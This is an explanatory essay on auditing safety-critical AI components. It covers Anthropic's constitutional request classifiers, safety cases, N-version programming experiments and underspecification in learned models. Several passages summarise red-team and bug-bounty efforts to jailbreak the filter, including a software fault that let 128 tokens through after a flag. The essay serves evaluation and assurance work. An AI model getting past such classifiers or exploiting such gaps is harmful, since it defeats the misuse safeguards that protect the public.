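# Independent third-party auditing of safety-critical AI components

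## What is being audited, and what counts as assurance?

A third-party audit is an examination of a product, process or claim by someone who neither made it nor has a stake in using it. Accountants examine company books and laboratories test car seats in this way. Outside audits of artificial intelligence are newer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judge that AI systems face less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains do.

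Safety-critical components are the parts of a system whose failure can cause serious harm. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use a standard engineering definition, under which a system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people, destroy significant property or damage the environment. They add that the most capable AI systems meet this definition in some of their uses. Whether a component is safety-critical therefore depends on how it is used. The same language model may well be safety-critical when it reads X-rays in a hospital but not when it drafts party invitations.

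An auditor tries to provide assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a component is true. The auditor therefore needs a specific claim, and "the model is safe" is too vague unless it states what use the model is safe for and what level of safety is required.

### Written software and learned components

Auditing developed around things that people design piece by piece, including conventional software. For example, a hospital infusion pump has a limiter that controls how fast a drug flows, and an engineer can write everything the limiter must do on one page. If the nurse enters a rate below the drug's maximum, the pump must deliver that rate. If the entry is above the maximum or is not a number, the pump must deliver nothing and sound the alarm. That page is a specification, a document that states what a component must do for every input it may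 receive. Anyone with the specification can pick an input, work out the right answer and check whether the pump gives it. A programmer who has never seen the original code could write the limiter again from it.

A learned component has no such page, because its behaviour comes from training on data, not from a programmer's instructions. Engineers choose the examples and the training procedure, and a computer then adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody decides in advance how the finished model will respond to an input unlike any of the examples, and its response depends on all the weights together.

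One such component is a request filter, a trained classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) that blocks requests to a chatbot for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Sharma, Tong and colleagues built one at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. They began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote example requests and answers for all the categories in the constitution. The researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by wrapping them in known jailbreaks (prompting tricks for getting round a chatbot's safeguards). Finally, they added harmless requests and trained a language model on all the examples to tell harmful requests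 from harmless ones.

In symbols, the filter is a function *s* that gives each request *x* a score *s(x)* between 0 and 1, together with a threshold *τ*. It blocks *x* whenever *s(x)* > *τ*. A person picked *τ*, which is a single number, and can defend the choice: a lower threshold stops more attacks and turns away more innocent users. Nobody picked *s*. (Deployed versions also score the chatbot's reply as it appears, and cut it off if the score climbs too high.)

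The constitution is the closest thing the filter has to a specification, but it falls well short of one. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) prints the short instructions for a similar yes-or-no classifier of conversations about chemical weapons. The answer is yes if a hypothetical or research framing still enables a real attack, and no if the chemistry is "clearly" for purposes permitted by the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons. These instructions are enough to classify the easy cases, but the hard ones depend on how "enables" and "clearly" are interpreted, and two careful chemists would classify some of them differently.

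In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its systems had blocked a request for help with a grant application, according to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. The proposed research would have altered how well chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic said such work could certainly lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. An auditor would have no reference answer for judging whether the block was correct.

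The filter is nonetheless safety-critical, and its makers treat it that way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls such classifiers a "second line of defense" behind the chatbot's own training and says they cost close to 5 percent of the expense of running some models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). By the end of November 2026, the company had delayed general release of some of its most advanced models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

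### What a test tells an auditor

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a shared vocabulary for this kind of work, *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The definition is rightly modest, because a test measures the object only on the inputs tried, under stated conditions.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a chatbot behind a prototype filter, offering up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question. After more than 3,000 hours, no participant had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The team also ran an automated test using jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The chatbot refused over 95 percent of them with its filter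 and 14 percent without it. The filter increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

The newer design in Anthropic's 2026 paper *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* refuses 0.05 percent of harmless queries. That is about 500 refusals per million harmless queries, compared with roughly 3,800 extra refusals under the older design. Attackers made 198,000 attempts on the new system over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which Anthropic reports as 0.005 per thousand queries. That figure is accurate, but it measures how rarely testers discovered a vulnerability, not how likely an attack is to succeed. Someone who already knows the vulnerability can reuse it until the developer fixes it, and their success rate could be much higher.

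### Safety cases

Measurements like these do not by themselves show that the chatbot is safe enough to release. Older industries connect measurements to such a claim in a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. A safety case has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. In the paper's sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

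British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. It spread partly because a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s had weakened confidence in the earlier practice, under which a manufacturer followed fixed design rules and did not have to consider safety any further once it had met them.

For something like the request filter, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work the argument through with a hypothetical developer. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that stands for what a would-be attacker needs. A red team, people whose job is to break the safeguards, then tries to get those requests answered, and the developer plots how many each member gets through against the hours spent. Those curves go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It estimates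 the expected harm from novices in a world without the chatbot, and again in a world with the guarded chatbot, given how much time novices are willing to spend. The claim to defend is then

*R*(guarded chatbot) − *R*(no chatbot) ≤ *T*,

where *R* is expected large-scale harm and *T* is a limit fixed beforehand. If the estimate exceeds *T*, the developer does not release. After release the red team carries on, and the developer undertakes to correct any drift towards the limit within, say, a month.

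Writing this out shows the supporting claims, each of which an outsider could check or dispute. The harmful requests must represent what real attackers ask for. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the live product. The red team must be at least as able and motivated as the people it stands in for. The model must behave in tests as it does in use. If any of these claims is false, the inequality may still appear to hold.

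Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners believe safety cases work, but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for this. They also cite the criticism that a weak, hard-to-review case can create false confidence. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written only to justify a decision already made.

Feakins and colleagues make a more specific criticism of the AI versions, which they say tend to argue at the end of development that a system is safe because testers could not make it misbehave. They compare this with aircraft, which are fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not just because they passed flight trials. The criticism is fair, though limited, and it gives auditors a reason to ask for more than the finished component. But an aircraft engineer usually knows why a design decision lowers a risk. The link between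 a choice of training data and what the filter later does is much looser, so evidence from the development process may carry less weight for a learned component than for a wing.

### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classifies checks by the checker's relation to the item being checked. A first-party check is done by the item's provider, a second-party check by someone with a user's interest in the item, such as a purchaser, and a third-party check by a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the item.

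These categories differ somewhat from everyday usage. An outside consultant whom the developer hires and controls is doing first-party work. On that reading, the 405 outsiders who attacked Anthropic's filter look more like first-party testers than independent ones, since Anthropic set the questions, the rewards and the criteria for success. Regulators count as second parties because they represent the interests of consumers and the public.

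Independence in this vocabulary means freedom from another's control or authority, so an independent auditor could work in the developer's own office. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. By November, the company had begun working with them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Whether such a team counts as a third party depends on who can direct it, overrule it or remove it.

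Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for third-party work based on deep, secure access to non-public information. They also propose a four-level scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit supports.

### Four questions for an auditor

Someone asked to audit the request filter may need to answer any of four questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

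*Is this the component that the developer described?* The figures for Anthropic's first filter actually come from two different filters. The 3,000 hours of human attack were spent on a prototype that Sharma and colleagues adapted from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that refused a good deal more than later versions. The 95 percent and the 0.38 points belong to a later filter, adapted from Claude 3.5 Haiku under a new constitution. Sharma and colleagues disclose this, but a customer who saw only the headline numbers might well assume that they all described one filter. Deployed systems also change. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its classifiers every 24 hours, so a filter that passed an audit would be replaced within a day. To answer the question, an auditor needs the component's provenance, the record of which data, code and steps produced it.

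*Did the developer run the reported tests as stated, and do the results repeat?* The auditor checks a claim about the past, which ISO/IEC calls verification. Much of the work concerns counting rules. The "3,000 hours" is a cautious estimate from usage logs, since the team's central figure was 4,720 hours, with a range from 3,242 to 7,417. The finding that nobody broke the prototype depends on what counts as a break. One participant's report looked like a full success until the team traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which had let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged the reply. The team did not count this report as a break. Anthropic's 2026 account, however, mentions a bug bounty programme in which somebody found one universal jailbreak. An auditor would want to know whether the two statements concern the same trial and the same filter.

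*Does it behave acceptably where people will use it?* ISO/IEC calls this validation, confirming that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. It was reasonable to leave the 128 tokens out of the classifier's score, but they matter for validation because a person seeking help with a weapon would have received them. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a component in isolation as if that settled the safety of the whole system. The system must also behave acceptably for legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, and deciding what is acceptable is as much a judgement about values as a measurement.

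*Is the developer's account complete and honest?* A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. Some omissions have good reasons; Sharma and colleagues withhold some details of their filter to avoid helping attackers. Others are harder to excuse. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had to the model. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's concession about Anthropic's own safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". To answer this question, auditors have to look for things nobody has pointed to and, in the hardest cases, rule out deliberate deception as well as error.

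### Six ways of checking

Outsiders have a handful of methods for pursuing these questions, and they differ mainly in how much the outsider does over again.

- Review of the original means examining the developer's own component, documents and test reports without rebuilding or retesting anything.
- In re-implementation, programmers write a component again from its specification, without sight of the original.
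- Re-execution is running the recorded training again, with the same data, code and settings, to see whether the same model results.
- Retraining produces a new model by the same recipe or description, and the auditor accepts that it will differ from the first.
- With fresh tests, outsiders leave the component as it is and run the developer's tests again or try inputs of their own.
- Deeper access lets auditors go beyond the outputs any user can see, to the model's weights and inner workings or to the data, logs and staff behind it.

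## Does independent re-implementation make ordinary software safer?

A programmer who has the one-page specification for the infusion pump's limiter can write a second limiter without seeing the first. An engineer can then feed both programs the same inputs and compare their outputs. (Re-implementing a program differs from rebuilding it, which means compiling the developer's own source code again.) The manufacturer can install the second limiter beside the first, so that each can compensate for errors in the other while the pump is running, or keep it in the laboratory and use disagreements between the two to find faults before the pump ships.

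Auditors mostly care about re-implementation in the laboratory, but researchers have studied installed re-implementations far more thoroughly. Their findings about shared mistakes apply to both.

### Several programs and a vote

In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs every version on each input, and a voter outputs the majority answer. With three versions, the system still gives the right answer if only one is wrong.

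A system with two versions of a program cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote, so it needs something safe to fall back on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early cases. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart for too long, because the aircraft could land safely without it. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the lights red.

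Independent re-implementation is attractive because three mediocre programs could make one excellent system if their failures were independent, meaning that one version's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million, and a majority of three would fail on about three in a million. Knight and Leveson cite a suggestion that companies could even buy their versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

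Whether re-implementation makes software safer depends on how independent the versions are. Programmers who never speak to each other may still find the same parts of a problem hard and make the same mistakes there.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Earlier experiments had found some common faults but could not settle the question statistically, so Knight and Leveson designed one that could. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification.

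The program was the decision-making part of a hypothetical anti-missile system, a problem that came from an aerospace company. It reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results, and a version failed a test if any of them was wrong.

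The two researchers tried to rule out mundane explanations for shared failures. They rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that another institute had run into when using it. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions by email, and when a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, they sent everyone the correction. Before entering the collection, each program also had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

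The right answers came from a twenty-eighth program, the "gold" version, which had been through several million tests in the earlier experiment. It could in principle have shared a mistake with all the others, and the experiment would have missed that mistake, so the published count of joint failures is, if anything, too low.

The students' 27 programs were reliable. Over one million random inputs, six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs.

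To find out how often such programs should fail together by coincidence, let *pᵢ* be the share of tests that version *i* failed. If the versions fail independently, the chance that none of them fails on a given test is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The chance that only version *i* fails is *P*₀ × *pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*), and adding this up over all 27 versions gives *P*₁, the chance of exactly one failure. Whatever remains is the chance that two or more fail:

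*P*ₘₒᵣₑ = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁.

If the versions had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures in a million tests, given the failure counts from the experiment. There were actually 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once.

A gap that large could hardly be luck. Under independence, the number *K* of joint failures in *n* tests follows a binomial distribution, which for a million tests is very close to a normal curve. One can therefore measure the surprise in standard deviations:

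*z* = (*K* − *nP*ₘₒᵣₑ) / √(*nP*ₘₒᵣₑ(1 − *P*ₘₒᵣₑ)).

A *z* above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level. Knight and Leveson got 100.51.

They then read the programs and found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. They explain two of these shared faults in detail.

One fault concerns the comparison of angles. The specification required programmers to compare angles using a supplied function that works to limited precision, but four of the 27 compared the cosines instead. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine of a very small angle barely changes as the angle does, so the cosines of two different angles can look equal after rounding. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version but made two versions fail on the same input only eight times, which shows that versions sharing a misconception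 do not always fail together.

The other shared fault did more damage in that respect. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer handled one of these cases and forgot the other. As a result, one version failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did.

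Knight and Leveson attribute the cosine fault to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the missing case to a poor grasp of geometry, not to the specification. Every shared fault in their preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, so one university's teaching doesn't explain them. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with other programs.

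### Was it just the students?

The experiment annoyed advocates of N-version programming. The best known, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, had helped propose the method in the 1970s. He and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the Virginia and Irvine programs were classroom exercises written without the proper discipline for N versions. They also argued that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small, since its specification ran to six pages and one student had solved it in 327 lines. UCLA had run its own experiment, with six versions in six programming languages. Its programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

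Knight and Leveson answered their critics nearly five years after their first results, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They point out that their students' programs failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, while the versions in an earlier UCLA experiment failed on 27 percent, though they concede that UCLA may have picked difficult inputs. The 200 tests were only an entrance check for the experiment, and the students had already done their own testing. The UCLA program in Pascal was also tiny by industrial standards, at 1,288 lines.

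Knight and Leveson's best point is that the UCLA group counted identical faults, whereas a voter compares only outputs, and two quite different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. Many of the joint failures in the Virginia and Irvine programs came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. Knight and Leveson could find no sign that anyone at UCLA had tested whether failures were independent. The 64-page UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms and data structures, so they argue that its six programs were practically the same design in different notation.

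*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues, 1991) reports a larger experiment, with 20 versions of an aerospace program written by 60 programmers from four universities. The versions' failures were again dependent, which mostly settled the matter. Kelly, one of the critics, was part of the team.

The critics were partly right. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) tabulates the faults that several versions shared. There were eight in the 1986 experiment, and one of them appeared in four versions. In a later flight-control experiment with a stricter procedure, the teams made only two such faults during development, and neither appeared in more than two of the 12 versions. After heavy acceptance testing, 11 of the 12 were free of faults. A stricter procedure seems to reduce the number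 of shared faults, even if it doesn't make the remaining failures independent.

N-version programming did also improve reliability on average. In the 1986 data, voting among groups of three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for single versions to 0.00004. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

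### Why isolated teams fail together

A year before the 1986 paper, Eckhardt and Lee had worked out for NASA why keeping the teams apart would not be enough. Their paper, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), starts from the idea that programmers get some inputs wrong more often than others. Let *t*(*x*) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input *x*, which is the proportion of all programmers who would get *x* wrong.

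Now take two versions from teams that have had no contact of any kind. For a given input *x*, each fails with probability *t*(*x*), and because the teams worked separately, both fail with probability *t*(*x*)². So far this is ordinary independence. But a system in use doesn't face one given input. It faces inputs drawn from the whole range, so the chance that both versions fail is the average of *t*² over all inputs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, and therefore

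*P*(both fail) = E[*t*²] = E[*t*]² + Var(*t*).

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be E[*t*]². The true probability is at least this large because a variance is never negative, and it equals E[*t*]² only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose that programmers always get 99 percent of inputs right, and that on the other 1 percent each has a 10 percent chance of going wrong. A single version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, or one in a thousand. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.001² of inputs, or one in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in ten thousand, which is 100 times as often. If one version fails, the input must be one of the hard 1 percent, so the chance that the other version fails too rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

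Eckhardt and Lee tested a range of hypothetical patterns of how difficulty varies across inputs. In one they thought reasonable to expect in practice, single versions fail on two inputs in ten thousand. A majority vote among five versions cuts that failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, rather than the five needed if failures were independent. If more than half of all programmers get certain inputs wrong, adding versions makes the system worse on those inputs, because the majority then tends to be wrong.

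Versions can also fail together for a reason that has little to do with what people find difficult, which Bishop calls error masking. Suppose a program works out several conditions and answers "yes" if any of them is true. A mistake in one condition stays hidden whenever another condition is true. Two versions with unrelated mistakes will therefore both look correct on the same inputs, and both show their mistakes on the rest. The missile program has a lot of this logic, and Bishop thinks it may be a worst case. That is a fair reason not to apply the tenfold excess to other software, although the later NASA program offered little scope for masking and its failures were still dependent.

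If tests show that each of two versions fails no more than once in a thousand demands, multiplying the two rates does not justify certifying the pair at one in a million. That claim requires testing the pair itself. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99 percent confidence in a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and one in ten thousand takes about 46,000. By the same calculation, one in a million takes about 4.6 million. For critical aircraft systems, the usual reading of the American rules is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

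### Making versions differ on purpose

Teams that merely avoid each other may still work in the same way. A manager could instead force them apart, for example with different programming languages or different methods of testing. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to cover this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method, A and B, now has its own difficulty function, and the chance that a version from each fails on the same input is

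*P*(both fail) = E[*t*ᴀ] × E[*t*ʙ] + Cov(*t*ᴀ, *t*ʙ).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so in theory two versions could fail together less often than independence predicts.

In the earlier example, 1 percent of inputs are hard for each method, with a 10 percent chance of error on those. If the same inputs are hard for both, joint failures occur once in ten thousand inputs, as before. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the rate halves. If the overlap is only due to chance, one in a hundred of A's hard inputs is hard for B, and the rate is one in a million, the same as if the versions failed independently. If there is no overlap, the versions never fail together.

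Bishop describes a pair of faults from a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. The faults were in similar functions of two of the programs, but one function always gave a 1 when it was wrong and the other always gave a 0, so the two could never be wrong at once.

This is much harder to arrange in advance. Nobody knows the difficulty function of a programming method, because measuring it would require many programs written by that method. Using different programming languages, the obvious way to force diversity, seems to have little effect on common faults in the experiments that Bishop reviews. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a second method can be so much worse than the first that a pair with one version from each fails more often than two versions from the better method. Boeing decided against diverse software for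 the 777 because it would have had to restrict conversations between its software engineers and system engineers, and those conversations are an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Assembling 27 programmers was a big undertaking in the 1980s. AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs, have made extra versions much easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts in all. Forty-eight passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the rest, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer.

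Ron and colleagues then ran a million random tests, using a reference program of their own to supply the right answers. The table sets their results beside the original ones. (They give the number of 1986 versions that failed at least once as 24, but the original failure counts show 21.)

| | Knight and Leveson, students | Ron and colleagues, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
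| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million tests, single version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million tests, three versions voting | about 40 | 131 |
| Joint failures predicted by independence | about 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs did not fail independently either (*z* was 29.20). Joint failures were 3.7 times the prediction, a smaller excess than in 1986, but one very bad version inflated the prediction. It failed on 10,469 inputs and, by the same arithmetic as before, accounts for about 85 of the 115 joint failures that independence predicts. Among the 13 Pascal versions alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with a prediction of 2.7.

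Most of the joint failures came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, the circumcircle is much bigger than the smallest enclosing circle, so a program can report that the points don't fit when they do. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agent systems. Agents learn from overlapping text, so they may well share misconceptions, as other separately trained models do.

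Ron and colleagues regard their results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. Of all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, 68 percent never failed, compared with 56 percent of single versions. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single versions to 130.99 for groups of three.

Voting protected well against the one bad version, which was responsible for more than half of all failures, because almost any two partners will outvote it. Voting did much less against the circle mistake, which several versions shared. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 groups of three would contain at least two versions with the mistake, close to the 5,452 groups that failed at least once. On those inputs, *t*(*x*) would be about 18/48, or 37.5 percent, and a vote of three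 would reduce the failure rate only to about 31 percent.

A smaller group of failures may come from an ambiguous specification. Two conditions require comparing angles with the limited-precision function, and some versions written by a Gemini model used a mathematically equivalent comparison that rounds differently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson held that none of their common faults came from an unclear specification, but Ron and colleagues judge the specification ambiguous on this point. If they are right, the Gemini versions count as failures only because they implement a different reading of it than the reference program does.

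### Reading the first program or writing a second

An auditor who has the developer's program and a limited budget has to choose between examining it and writing another. The most direct comparison is *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination* (Shimeall and Leveson, 1991). It compares the faults that five techniques detect: voting between versions, testing, careful reading of the code, automatic analysis of how data moves through a program, and assertions, which are checks that programmers insert to raise an alarm when a value looks wrong.

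*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a University of California thesis, reports the results of applying the same five techniques to separately written versions of one program. Voting between untested versions may improve reliability too little for systems where reliability matters, and it cannot replace testing. Most of the faults escaped four of the five techniques, so an auditor who relies on a single technique risks missing faults that another would have caught.

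In back-to-back testing, engineers run two versions of a program on the same inputs in the laboratory and compare the outputs. This is convenient because nobody has to know the right answers beforehand. No one could work out the correct response to a million radar pictures by hand, but a computer can list every input on which the two versions differ, and people then need to study only those.

The objection is that two versions with the same fault will agree, so comparing them won't reveal it. In the 1986 data, when a randomly chosen version failed on an input, a second randomly chosen version also failed on it about 1.8 percent of the time. That is some 26 times the rate expected if versions failed independently, and too high to support a claim of one failure in a million. It matters far less for finding faults, because comparing the two versions would still have exposed about 98 percent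 of the failures.

The figure for the coding agents is less reassuring. If 18 of the 48 versions had the circle mistake, an auditor who compared one of those 18 with another version chosen at random would have picked a second faulty one 36 percent of the time. Extra versions help an audit in a way that they do not help a vote, because one disagreement is enough to start an investigation. With three further versions, the chance that all of them share the mistake falls to about 4 percent.

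Results from experiments on back-to-back testing may differ so much because the experiments handled disagreements between programs differently. When the three-country reactor team repeated its project, it examined all three programs whenever any two disagreed, and found 31 of 33 faults. Bishop contrasts this with two experiments that counted a fault as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program. Back-to-back testing found 18 of 27 faults in one, on the missile programs, and 123 of 270 in the other. In both, it still did as well as any other method the researchers tried.

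Second versions also revealed errors outside the programs. The reactor team's comparison uncovered a fault common to the original programs, which everyone had believed to be perfect. An incorrect acceptance test had caused the fault, so a review that relied on that test would have missed it. In the project's first round, every fault that back-to-back testing revealed came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Most of these faults appeared in only one of the three programs, because the teams had filled the gaps differently. Writing a program from a document also requires reading it closely. In the 20-version NASA experiment, each team sent the coordinators an average of 150 questions.

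Faults that several programmers share are also hard to find by other means. Knight and Leveson report that, in the comparison of techniques, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They suspect that people who design tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

Writing more versions of a program won't reveal an error in the specification, because every team will build in the same error and the programs will agree. Bishop therefore suggests that it may make more sense to use diversity at a higher level of the system, as nuclear plants do by having both shutdown rods and boronated water to stop a reaction.

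When two programs disagree, someone also has to decide which of them is wrong. For the infusion pump's limiters, an engineer can do that in a few minutes with the one-page specification. It takes longer in a case like the missile program's angles, where someone first has to settle what the specification means.

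## What is a learned component checked against when no specification defines it?

When two pump limiters disagree, a specification can settle which is right, but no specification can do this for two request filters. The training data show a filter what the developer wants it to do, but they may not settle the disagreement either, because the same data usually fit many different models.

### Many models fit the same data

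D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, show this first with a model that has only two unknown numbers. It describes an epidemic in a population of *N* people, of whom *I* are infected and *S* can still catch the disease:

d*I*/d*t* = *β*(*I*/*N*)*S* − *I*/*D*.

Here *β* is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and *D* is how long they stay infectious. In the first weeks nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. Early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. If it is 0.1 a day, the counts fit both an illness that lasts two days with *β* = 0.6 and one that lasts 20 days with *β* = 0.15. In the model, the two-day illness peaks with about 1.5 percent of the population infected at once, and the 20-day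 illness peaks with about 30 percent.

Neural networks have millions or billions of unknown numbers, and the same thing happens on a larger scale. Write the average error of a model *f* as

*R*(*f*) = E[*ℓ*(*f*(*X*), *Y*)],

where *ℓ* is a penalty for answering *f*(*X*) when the right answer is *Y*, and the average runs over data of the kind the developer trained on. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same low *R*. Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from the training data. That test estimates *R*, so it can't tell these models apart. Which one the developer ends up with depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples.

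The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, identical except for the random seed. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, averaging 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not predict which copies would do best on the pixelated ones. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16 percent of ordinary photographs and for 51 percent of a collection showing everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

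*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) traces the general idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 described how several competing models can account for the same data equally accurately. D'Amour and colleagues showed that this effect occurs in the sort of deep-learning systems companies deploy, including classifiers of eye scans and skin conditions.

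Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a released speech-recognition model six times with different seeds. Every run began from the same weights, so the seed could affect little more than the order of the training data and which connections were randomly switched off during training. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings like those used in training, and by 8.57 points on a more varied collection. The run that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the varied ones. Using more training data, with more variety, reduced the seed's effect on the gaps between demographic groups but did not remove it.

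*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) describes the same problem in classifiers of toxic posts, which are similar to the request filter. Classifiers with similar average performance can give the same post opposite labels because of a choice as minor as the random seed.

There is some evidence that model size helps. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained from different seeds grow more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do. The larger models agree sooner and more reliably on common words than on rare ones, which limits the benefit for a request filter because attackers look for unusual wording.

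### How aviation ties code to requirements

Aviation has the most developed method for showing that software does what its requirements state and nothing else. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on board aircraft, developers turn the requirements for the whole system into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and finally into source code. They must be able to trace any requirement through these stages to the code that implements it, and any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

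Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure which code those tests run. If some code never runs, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.
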